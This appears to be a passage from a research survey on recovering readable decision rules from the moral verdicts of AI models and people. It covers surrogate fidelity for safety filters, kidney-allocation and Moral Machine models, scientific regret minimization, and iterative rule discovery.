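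| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE did better on six datasets and tied on the other. For Llama Guard, GELPE did better on five. But the share of matching labels is misleading when one label is much more common. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labels everything harmful can match close to 100% of the labels. On XSTest, GELPE matched 63% of Llama Guard's labels, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE. The low F1 score suggests that GELPE's rules labelled almost nothing harmful and matched mainly where Llama Guard's label was also "harmless".

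Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.8, among other criteria, before it calls a surrogate faithful. R1 and R2 both match 75% of the verdicts in the example, but R1's kappa is 0 and R2's is 0.5. Kappa therefore gives R2 credit for containing part of the model's rule.

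Much of GloVE's performance for Granite Guardian depended on the entailment check. Without it, fidelity fell from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm, but rose from 93% to 100% on HarmBench.

Gajcin et al. also tested whether people could use the rules. They gave 18 colleagues either GloVE's or GELPE's explanations and asked them to predict the filter's labels for ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, though the GloVE group rated its explanations as more useful. According to the researchers, participants struggled to understand GloVE's rules, but the rules had a fidelity of only 60% or 74% on this dataset, depending on the filter, so even someone who applied them perfectly would often have been wrong.

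### Thresholds and tallies in kidney allocation

Much of the detailed work on moral cases fits readable models to people's choices rather than a language model's. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about which of two patients should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

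In difficult cases, four participants tallied points for each patient, while eight based their decision on a single prominent feature. Some participants gave a feature more or less weight depending on the patient's other features, for example by counting child dependents only if the patient was young. A linear score can represent the tallies but not thresholds or changing weights. If-then rules can represent both, but Keswani and colleagues think it might take an impractically large number of rules to cover every situation.

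Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a surrogate to recover such rules. It first transforms each feature and then compares the totals:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values on feature $i$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in totals into a probability. The program learns each curve $h_i$ from the choices and requires it to move in only one direction. If every curve is a straight line, this is ordinary logistic regression. If $h_i$ is 0 for no dependents and 1 for any number above that, it expresses the threshold from the interviews. An extended version lets one feature change the curves of the others.

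The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people and to each of five simulated agents that used rules from the interviews. The table shows average accuracy on held-out choices.

| Surrogate | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

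The two-stage model predicted people's verdicts only slightly better than logistic regression did, but it gave quite different rules. For one participant in Study One, the two-stage model was 78% accurate and the logistic regression 76%. The logistic regression showed that dependents and drinking mattered most and that past crimes hardly counted. The two-stage model also showed that going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that life expectancy counted only for patients without dependents. The two-point difference in accuracy is too small to show that this participant reasoned that way. The simulated agents are better evidence, because the researchers knew their rules and the fitted curves recovered thresholds such as "more than six years on the waiting list".

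Language models may be easier to fit than people because they usually give the same answer when a case is repeated. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put 14 kidney allocation cases to language models from 2024 and 2025, 60 times each. Between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers went against its own majority choice. The figure for human participants was 17.3%, but that includes disagreement between people, so it doesn't measure how often one person changes their answer. Several models favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking also differed. A surrogate fitted only to cases that vary one feature at a time would miss how such a model combines features.

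### Moral contexts and a small Moral Machine model

The kidney models apply one formula to every case. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) instead learn groups of cases, called moral contexts, in which people judge the same action alike. They wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest, and 101 people responded to scenarios from the set with "blame", "neutral" or "support".

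Their program takes the scenarios for one action one at a time and measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each scenario's responses and the average responses in every existing context. If the smallest divergence is below 0.12, the scenario joins that context; otherwise it starts a new one. The program also merges contexts that have become nearly identical. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger approaching his barn at night. The responses were 18% blame, 24% neutral and 59% support. The closest context averaged 8%, 33% and 59%, a divergence of about 0.06, so the scenario joined it.

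A language model then describes each context by a few factual features, such as an armed attacker or a victim's consent. The program learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign scenarios to contexts. It then predicts the most common response in the assigned context. Averaged across three language models, these predictions matched the majority response in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the same models judged the scenarios directly. The comparison favours the new method because it had learned from the survey and the models judging directly had not. One of those models also often failed to give any of the three permitted answers.

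The program adds a context whenever none of the existing ones fits, so nobody has to decide in advance how many there should be. But it needs graded responses to tell contexts apart. If an AI model gives the same answer to a case nearly every time, the contexts will be little more than "permissible" and "impermissible", and only the features will explain the difference between them.

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The network has about 104,000 parameters and matches 77% of people's choices on held-out scenarios. By adding characters to simulated scenarios, they estimated that a pregnant woman raised the network's probability of sparing a group by 12 percentage points, while a criminal lowered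 it by 10.

A network of this size is easier to study than a large language model, but nobody can read a rule directly from its parameters. So Goel and colleagues used the network's choices between pairs to derive a weight for each type of character. Adding up the weights on each side predicted 92% of the network's decisions. Always choosing the more common side would have predicted 78%, so the weights achieved about 65% of the possible improvement. The 92% measures agreement with the network, not with the people, whose choices the network itself often gets wrong.

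### Why a good fit may not be enough

Choosing a form of surrogate creates a new set of hypotheses, and the true rule may be missing from that set too. The program returns the best surrogate in the set even if none is close. Comparing the surrogate with a more flexible predictor can show that its form is too simple, but the features may also be inadequate, as they are when B is missing.

The two-stage kidney model cannot exactly reproduce one of the agents it was tested on. The agent gives one point to whichever patient would gain more years of life, however large the difference. To match this for patients who would gain 5, 10 and 15 years, the model's curve would have to rise by one point from 5 to 10 and by another from 10 to 15. It would then give two points for the difference between 5 and 15, but the agent gives only one. Even so, Cousins and colleagues found that the two-stage model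 predicted this agent better than logistic regression or a decision tree.

Overall fidelity is an average weighted by how common each type of case is. In the example where only 2% of cases are lies of types 6 and 8, R2 is right 98% of the time but wrong on every one of those lies. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure this with the largest gap between overall fidelity $F$ and the fidelity $F_j$ for any group $j$,

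$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j),$$

which is 98 points for R2. On data from finance, law school admissions, intensive care and criminal justice, they found that fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. Giving such groups more weight during fitting reduced the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar problem with a language model trained to simulate survey respondents. The researchers compared how strongly traits such as age and political orientation predicted the simulated answers and the real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two patterns scored 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, though some groups were small.

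To calculate $F_j$, an investigator must already know which groups to compare and have enough cases from each. A group that makes up 1% of cases will appear three times on average in 300 held-out cases, with about a 5% chance of not appearing at all.

Searching for specific faults can do better than averaging. Liu and Yang planted flaws in 24 of their clinical models. One flaw reversed the effect of unconsciousness and changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, yet GPT-6 Astra found it in all three of its audits. The prompt had asked for effects that contradict medical knowledge, and unconsciousness should clearly raise a stroke patient's risk. An investigator of moral verdicts has no such standard, because the aim is to discover the model's rule, however odd. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60% of those the researchers could test were not confirmed, so investigators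 would need to check each suspected exception against new verdicts.

Several surrogates may also fit almost equally well. A Rashomon set is the set of models that fit within a chosen tolerance of the best one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a program that lists all the decision trees in this set up to a given size, starting with the best. Many may be the same rule written as different trees, as *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) points out, but others give different answers on some kinds of cases. If a program reports only the top tree, the investigator won't see any different rules that fit almost as well.

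The best surrogate may also depend on which responses are used to fit it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), the source of the human data that Cousins and colleagues used, found that models fitted to people's choices in one session made significantly different predictions from models fitted to their choices in another.

Of the sixteen possible rules in H and C, four tie for the best fit at 75%: "never permitted", "permitted if H", "permitted if H and C" and "permitted if H and not C". They differ only on lies that prevent serious harm, so an investigator with this list would know to test more of those. But the model permits half of those lies and rejects the other half, depending on B. If the new cases include both kinds in equal numbers, each rule will again match the verdicts on half of them, so the tie will remain.

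## Using a flexible predictor to find what the rules miss

When candidate rules match equally many of the model's verdicts, an investigator can examine the cases they get wrong. Each difference between a rule's prediction and the model's verdict is called a residual. If nearly all the lies that R2 ("permitted if H") gets wrong help the speaker's own side, the investigator may well notice B. Statisticians have long improved their models this way, but the method works badly when verdicts are noisy.

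Suppose that only 20 out of 1,000 lies both prevent serious harm and benefit the speaker's side, and that the model departs from its rule one time in ten. R2 will be wrong on roughly 18 of those 20. It will also be wrong on 98 of the other 980, just because the model departed from its rule. The investigator then has 116 mistakes to read, and B explains 18 of them.

Scientific regret minimization, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) introduced in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tries to pick out the mistakes that a better rule could have avoided. It has five steps:

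1. Train a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, on all the verdicts, without building in any moral theory.
2. Fit a readable model to the same verdicts.
3. List the cases on which the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Work out what those cases have in common, name it and add it to the readable model.
5. Refit the readable model and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

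In the example, a network that had learned the pattern would give each of the 20 lies a 10% chance of being permitted, while R2, with its usual allowance for error, would give each a 90% chance. The two would differ by 80 percentage points on these lies and hardly at all on the rest, so the 20 lies would be at the top of the list.

### Why a network can be a better guide than the data

Write $f(x)$ for the model's true tendency to permit case $x$, and $y = f(x) + \epsilon$ for the recorded verdict, where the noise $\epsilon$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. If $g$ is the readable model, its expected squared residual against the data is

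$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(f-g)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The first term on the right is the readable model's true error. (Expanding the square also gives a term $2\epsilon(f-g)$, which averages to zero.) For a lie of type 6, $f$ is 0.1 and R2 predicts 0.9, so the true error is 0.64, the noise adds $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the total is 0.73. Noise distorts the top of the list more than it distorts the average, because the worst flukes become more extreme as the number of distinct cases grows. An investigator who reads only the largest residuals will therefore mostly be reading flukes.

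Replacing the data with the network's prediction $\hat f$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\hat f-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[(f-g)^2 + 2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2\Big].$$

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the network is the better guide when what it adds to the true error is smaller than the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[2(f-g)(\hat f-f) + (\hat f-f)^2\Big] < \sigma^2.$$

If the network is typically off by 0.1, in directions unrelated to R2's mistakes, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.09. The network's error shrinks as the dataset grows, so a large enough dataset should meet the condition. The researchers checked this by fitting a straight line to noisy data from a known curve. Once the network's error fell below the noise, the gaps between network and line tracked the line's true errors better than the raw residuals did.

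Even a network that copied R2 exactly would satisfy the inequality, because the left side would then be $-\mathbb{E}(f-g)^2$, but there would be no differences to inspect. Nobody can calculate the left side for real data either, since $f$ is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues therefore treated their dataset as large enough once the network predicted better than the readable model, a test that an exact copy would fail.

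Psychologists have found such gaps in other kinds of decisions. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) warns that a simple model of how people explore uncertain options may treat a regular pattern as noise, much as an investigator could attribute R2's mistakes to a 25% error rate. Its neural networks raised a measure of fit, where 0 means no better than a null model, from 0.217 to between 0.312 and 0.385. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes an earlier study of the board game four-in-a-row. In that study, networks trained on 82.8 million moves exposed failures in a model of players' planning that had not been apparent from the raw data.

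### Fifteen million decisions about self-driving cars

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on 15,226,477 decisions from the Moral Machine experiment, all about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their readable model scores each group $S$ by adding up weights:

$$V(S) = \sum_{k} w_k\, n_k(S) + \sum_{j} b_j\, p_j(S).$$

Here $n_k(S)$ is the number of characters of type $k$ in the group, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and $w_k$ is the weight of one such character. Each $p_j(S)$ is 1 if principle $j$ applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and $b_j$ is its weight. The starting version, called the hybrid model, had two principles. One penalized a group if saving it required the car to swerve, and the other penalized a group if its members were crossing illegally. If $L$ is the left group and $R$ the right one, the chance of saving the left group is $e^{V(L)}/(e^{V(L)}+e^{V(R)})$.

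The hybrid model had 22 weights. The network had over 3,000 parameters and 42 inputs: the number of each of the 20 character types on each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. The hybrid model predicted better with little data, but the network overtook it as the dataset grew.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principles only | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Character weights only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
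| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| First iteration | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Second iteration | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| Third iteration | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| Fourth iteration | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Lookup table | 80.4% | 0.890 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives "save the left group" a higher probability for a random decision that went left than for one that went right. The lookup table predicts each dilemma's most common answer. The researchers scored it on the same decisions used to build it, but tested the other models on held-out dilemmas. The table is therefore always right about a dilemma that only one person answered, so 80.4% probably overstates what any rule could achieve.

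The largest raw residual shows why the researchers didn't rely on the data. It came from a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who answered, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, while the hybrid model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers found 44 very similar dilemmas, and in each, only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans.

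Agrawal and colleagues call the odd result noise, but sampling error on 649 answers is only about 1.5 points, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps one user or program answering repeatedly. This dilemma topped the list of raw residuals in all four iterations, so an investigator working from the raw data would have seen it every time.

The largest differences between the hybrid model and the network were more useful, and came from dilemmas in which a human was crossing illegally and an animal legally. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the same researchers' earlier analysis of 12.5 million decisions, includes a dilemma in which the car will hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally unless it swerves into a cat crossing legally. The network predicted that 80% of people would save the woman, close to the actual 78%. The readable model predicted only 41%, because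 its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value it gave a woman and a cat.

The researchers concluded that people also follow a principle of saving humans over animals regardless of the signal. The next group of large differences suggested a similar principle favouring the young over the old. Both contrasts were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had deliberately varied, so the researchers already had terms for the most important features. The first iteration added all six. Beyond these, the second added separate principles for pregnant women and doctors, and finer divisions of age. The third and fourth added combinations of two and three conditions, such as a car heading for humans who are crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals.

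The four rounds of work improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but before them the hybrid model had predicted the opposite of what most people chose on some kinds of dilemma, such as the woman and the cat. An automatic search did worse, with an accuracy of only 75.8%. It started from more than 1,500 features, including combinations of two and three inputs, and discarded the unimportant ones until 181 were left. "Humans versus animals" depends on all 20 character types at once, so no combination of three inputs can express it. Each of the final model's roughly 200 weights has a clear meaning, but there are too many for anyone to hold in mind, so the model as a whole is hard to read.

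### Three patterns and their replications

Anyone who looks through enough residuals will find a pattern. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three of their findings in preregistered experiments, recording their predictions before collecting data from 2,086 people recruited online.

The researchers first found that, after they added the principle about humans and animals, their model made new mistakes when the human was a criminal. In the original data, 37% to 56% of people saved a criminal over a dog, depending on the signal and the car's position, compared with 61% to 85% for a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. The new participants saved all four more often, but they still saved the criminal less often than the others (63% to 78%, against 79% to 91%). All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

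The second involved children who cross illegally. Suppose people choose between a girl and an old woman, and then between the same two with another woman added to each side. A sum of weights treats these as the same choice. In the original data, when the car was heading for a girl who was crossing illegally, 66% of people saved her, but only 53% saved her side when it also included the woman. The researchers suggest that people excuse children, but not adults, for breaking the law. They predicted a difference in four comparisons and none in eight, and were right about three of the four and seven of the eight. However, the differences in the supplementary table for the new experiment are in the opposite direction to the original data and the paper's explanation, which may be a labelling error.

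In the third pattern, people gave some pedestrians the benefit of the doubt when there was no crossing signal. They saved a woman or an athlete in the car's path at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing, but treated a man or a large person almost like someone crossing illegally. In the new experiment, 14% of people saved an adult man when there was no signal, below the halfway point of 25%. All eight predictions held.

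### Letting a language model write the revisions

The method needs a lot of data to train the network, and someone has to study the list of differences until they find a pattern. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) calls the second requirement the "method of staring". It removes both requirements by using a ready-made predictor and having a language model propose the revisions.

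The predictor was Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. It is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It can predict choices in a new experiment without further training, which makes the method usable on small datasets.

The Centaur paper includes a partly manual trial. Participants saw two fictitious products, each with an approval or disapproval from four experts, and judged which product was better. They knew how reliable each expert was. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, suggested that people count approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers scored this rule by the Akaike information criterion,

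$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual choices. Lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. When the researchers inspected the ten choices with the largest gaps, they saw that people had always picked the product with fewer approvals but the backing of a more reliable expert. They replaced the two-stage rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and favouring the more reliable experts. The score fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

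The fully automated version used the same task, with 96 choices per participant. It began with one of three textbook strategies written as a short computer program. In each round, the procedure fitted the program to every participant and flagged the choices $y$ for which

$$\ln P_{\text{Centaur}}(y) - \ln P_{g}(y) \ge 0.05,$$

where $P_g$ is the program's probability. If Centaur gave the participant's actual choice 80%, for example, a program that gave it 76% would just cross the threshold. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then received the program and the flagged choices and wrote an improved program. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7 over ten runs from each starting strategy, and the best program scored 71.7. Binz and colleagues describe one of the best programs, which gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, and several others arrived at the same idea.

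The best automatic program thus matched the one people had revised by hand. But it was the best of 30, and the researchers calculated its score on the choices that had guided the revisions. AIC penalizes fitted parameters but doesn't correct for searching through many programs. The task was also easier in one respect than finding B. The prompt listed all four experts' ratings and how reliable each expert was, so Qwen3 only had to combine these in a new way rather than think of a consideration that nobody had mentioned.

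### Verdicts that an investigator can ask for again

Agrawal and colleagues could not go back to the 649 people and ask them again. An investigator studying an AI model can put the same case to it as often as the budget allows. If $\bar y$ is the average of $m$ independent answers, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\bar y-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(f-g)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.09$, averaging nine answers per case reduces the noise to 0.01, the same as the error of the hypothetical network above. The investigator with 116 mistakes to read could repeat only those cases, asking about each lie five more times and taking the majority answer. If one in ten of the model's answers is stray, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. About 97 of the 98 stray verdicts would disappear, and nearly all of the remaining 19 or so mistakes would involve B. This would take 580 extra queries and would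 not require a network.

Repeated queries also show whether a rare exception is stable. If the examined model really makes an exception for one case in a thousand, a network will probably treat it as noise, as it did with the 649 answers.

Many models are consistent enough for this to be practical. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 2,939 everyday conflicts from an internet forum, three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent, did so in 86.6%. The inconsistency was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. If a model is evenly split on a case, the majority answer means little, so the investigator should record the split as something for a rule to predict.

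Repetition removes only random error, though. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the same conflicts retold from a different point of view, 24.3% of the verdicts changed. When they asked for an explanation before the verdict, 22.8% changed. So an investigator who repeats one wording fifty times gets a precise measurement only for that wording.

The answer format can add another stable bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, asking in some whether they approved of an action and in others whether they opposed it. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, showed no such preference for a word, but it favoured the affirmative verdict even when the labels were only A and B. Residuals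 from such a model's verdicts could look like a moral exception when they reflect only response bias. To avoid fixed answer options, a researcher can have the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify the statement. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the statements they both scored.

A network remains useful when queries are expensive or the cases are too varied to repeat. It can also search for cases that nobody has written yet. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) automate the search for anomalies, which are small sets of examples that a theory cannot explain. The Allais paradox is a famous one. Many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of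 \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so under expected utility theory the preference should not change.

One of their two procedures looks for neighbouring cases that every version of the theory treats alike but a trained network treats differently. Lies of types 5 and 6 are such a pair, because no rule in H and C can separate them. With a network trained on people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, the procedures rediscovered known anomalies and produced new ones. New participants violated expected utility theory on the generated examples about as often as people do on the Allais paradox. An investigator could put similar pairs to an AI model within minutes.

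### Naming the feature, and what the network cannot see

Someone still has to look at the 20 lies and say what they share. Agrawal and colleagues regard this step as an advantage, because a person can reject a feature that predicts well for the wrong reason. They mention networks that seemed to read medical scans but had learned to use information about which hospital the images came from. But a person can also misidentify what the lies share. If most of the 20 liars are political campaigners, "the speaker is a campaigner" fits nearly as well as "the lie benefits the speaker's side".

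Language models are at least as prone to this mistake. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, had language models read a simple model's largest errors, propose what it was missing and write a formula to correct it. On artificial data with a hidden formula, the corrections raised the share of variance explained from 37% to 91%, and all eight contained both hidden terms. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes so that there was nothing to find, the method did not produce a false improvement.

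Their test of names went less well. In data on protein production, they swapped the labels of the chemical ingredients, and the language model still produced a correction with an equally fluent biochemical explanation. Two non-expert readers flagged 80 of 100 such corrections as implausible, while language-model judges flagged between 55 and 69. This check is weaker for moral verdicts, because the examined model's rule may really be implausible. A better check is to write new pairs of lies that differ only in the named feature. If the examined model permits a campaigner's lie to protect a stranger but not a shopkeeper's lie to protect a fellow shopkeeper, the original name for the feature was wrong.

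The network can also miss factors, because it can only use the inputs it receives. The 42 inputs in the Moral Machine study described each dilemma completely but contained nothing about the participants, who came from more than 200 countries. Any disagreement between kinds of people therefore counted as noise. In the lying example, if all eight types are equally common, a network that receives only H and C will learn that the model permits half of all lies that prevent serious harm. It will differ from R2 by 40 points on each of types 5 to 8, so the list won't show that B matters.

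A network that reads the full text of each case is less likely to have this problem, though it may need many examples to pick up a rare feature. Repeated queries can also help reveal the problem, because the model permits the same lies every time and rejects the others every time, while the original network gives each of these lies a 50% chance of being permitted. A predictor that is uncertain where the model is consistent lacks either an input or enough training data. The investigator can then compare the full text of the lies the model permits with that of the lies it rejects.

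## Revising and adding candidates in rounds

Comparing the lies that the model permits with the lies it rejects may be enough to make the investigator think of B. But "permitted if H and not B" is then only one more candidate. The investigator has to test it on new verdicts, and these may show that it needs changing too. The work therefore goes in rounds:

1. A proposer suggests candidate rules that would explain the verdicts so far.
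2. An executor applies every candidate to every case.
3. A program scores each candidate by how many verdicts it gets right, minus a charge for length.
4. If the best candidate still gets too many wrong, the proposer sees its mistakes and either revises it or suggests something different. The new candidates go back to step 2.
5. If the best candidate does well enough, the investigator collects verdicts on new cases. Some are discriminating tests and some are an audit sample. Then the scoring starts again.
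6. The investigator stops when the best candidate keeps predicting new verdicts without further changes, or when the budget runs out.

ICAI+ carries out the first four steps for single principles, but it uses comparisons that people made in advance, so it can't collect judgments on new cases.

### Proposing rules and applying them

In an early test of this loop, a language model was good at step 1 and bad at step 2. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a few pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for the rule connecting them. The tasks involved working out which objects set off a machine, translating a made-up language, transforming lists of numbers, and redrawing patterns of coloured squares on a 5×5 grid.

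GPT-4 proposed one or five rules at a time, and a program applied them. (If a rule was in ordinary English, GPT-4 first translated it into code.) The score of a rule $h$ was the share of the $k$ examples it got right,

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[I(h)(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

where $I(h)$ is the rule in a form that a computer can run. The best rule went back to GPT-4 with a list of the examples it got wrong, showing the correct output and the rule's output for each. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final answers were right on every held-out example.

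| Method | Machine | Made-up language | Lists | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers without a stated rule | 28% | 0% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-4 as its own checker, three rounds | 32% | 0% | 52% | 9% |
| One rule, no revision | 45% | 46% | 42% | 4% |
| Five rules, no revision | 48% | 70% | 52% | 9% |
| One rule, three rounds | 47% | 95% | 53% | 7% |
| Five rules, three rounds | 59% | 85% | 61% | 15% |

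Revision and extra candidates both helped on most tasks. On the made-up language, though, three rounds with five candidate rules each did worse than three rounds with one. Qiu and colleagues suspect the procedure picked rules that fitted the 14 training examples too closely.

When GPT-4 had to apply its own rules without the program, its score on the made-up language fell from over 80% to almost zero. A single wrong example out of eight also hurt its performance substantially, even when the prompt warned that some examples might be wrong. Wrong examples hurt people's performance too, but less. GPT-4's sensitivity to errors is another reason to repeat the query behind each apparent mistake before showing the mistake to a proposer.

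Language models have since become far better at puzzles of this kind, so GPT-4's scores are a poor guide to how well current models apply exact rules. For moral rules, a language model still has to decide what counts as "serious harm". But if it labels each case once for H, C and B, a program can apply a rule such as "permitted if H and not B" to the labels as easily as it can apply a rule about lists.

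### When to enlarge the hypothesis set

Qiu and colleagues stopped revising as soon as a rule fitted all the examples. By that standard, the investigator would stop at R2 ("permitted if H") after the three opening tests. Suppose the investigator continues to an audit sample in which all eight types are equally common, and the model departs from its rule one time in ten. R2 will get about 30% of the verdicts wrong, R1 ("never permitted") just as many, and R3 ("permitted if C") half, so moving probability among the three can't help. If the best candidate makes clearly more mistakes than the model's own inconsistency explains, the investigator needs a new candidate.

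Murphy built this decision into the Model Discovery Agent. After each experiment, the system measures how far the best model's predictions are from the results,

$$e = \operatorname*{median}_{j}\ \frac{|y_j - \hat y_j|}{\max(|y_j|,\, c)},$$

where $y_j$ is the measured result of experiment $j$, $\hat y_j$ is the prediction, and $c$ is a small number that prevents division by almost zero. If $e$ is below a threshold, the system only updates the weights of its existing models. If $e$ is above the threshold, a language model sees the data, and in the chemistry tasks also the current models' errors, and proposes a batch of new models.

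The language model has no say in how well its proposals score. A separate program fits each one to all the data and calculates the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = N\ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{N} + C\ln N,$$

where $N$ is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared errors and $C$ is the number of constants that the program had to fit. Each model's weight is proportional to $e^{-\mathrm{BIC}/2}$, so a model with more constants must fit better to earn the same weight. The system keeps at most 24 models in the chemistry tasks. It cuts this to six once one model has over 90% of the weight and a median error of 5% or less.

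In one run, the system had nine models when a poor fit after the sixth measurement led it to propose more, and five new ones survived. After the eighth measurement, one model had over 90% of the weight and fitted well, so the system discarded all but six. By the fifteenth, the fit was poor again. Three new models replaced three old ones, and the error on held-out experiments dropped sharply when the system adopted one of them. The earlier leading model had met the system's standards for both weight and fit, but further experiments showed that it was inadequate.

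Murphy tested how much the new proposals helped on 57 simulated enzyme reactions. Nine followed standard laws that the system had from the start, and 48 followed compound laws that it did not have. A run passed if the system predicted held-out reaction rates accurately enough. After 15 measurements, the system's pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than that of a version restricted to the nine standard laws. Both versions always passed on the nine standard reactions, so the whole difference came from the compound ones, where it was 40 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adding candidates during the run, because the full system also got up to 12 proposals from the language model at the start.

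The median error would be a poor trigger for expanding the set of candidates when the data are moral verdicts. Murphy chose the median so that a few extreme measurements would not trigger an expansion, and acknowledges that it can delay the response to one informative failure. A verdict is either right or wrong, so the error on each case is 0 or 1, and the median is 0 for any rule that gets more than half the cases right. R2 would therefore never trigger an expansion. The investigator should use the share of wrong verdicts instead.

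Even after an expansion, Murphy's system assigns no probability to models that nobody has proposed, so it has to repeat the check on errors in each round, even when the weights strongly favor one model.

### Rebuilding the set in every round

A revised rule tends to stay close to the first guess. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 usually made only small changes to a failing rule, so it did not recover when its first rule was wrong. One way to avoid this is to discard the candidates after each round and generate new ones from all the data.

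Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, did this with small neural networks. They studied two simulated agents that learned from rewards which of several options to choose. In each cycle, the program trained new networks from scratch, with penalties of different strengths that forced some to be simpler than others. It then selected a few that predicted held-out choices well and searched for the sequence of rewards on which their predictions differed most. The agent's choices under those rewards became the next piece of data.

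After 100 such experiments, the researchers recovered the correct structure of both agents in all eight runs. Random testing needed 1,000 experiments to do as well, and across all measures ATLAS needed a fifth to a tenth as many experiments as random testing. However, the networks could represent each agent's true rule from the start. Éltető and colleagues cite studies in which random experiments beat chosen ones because the models guiding the choice were wrong.

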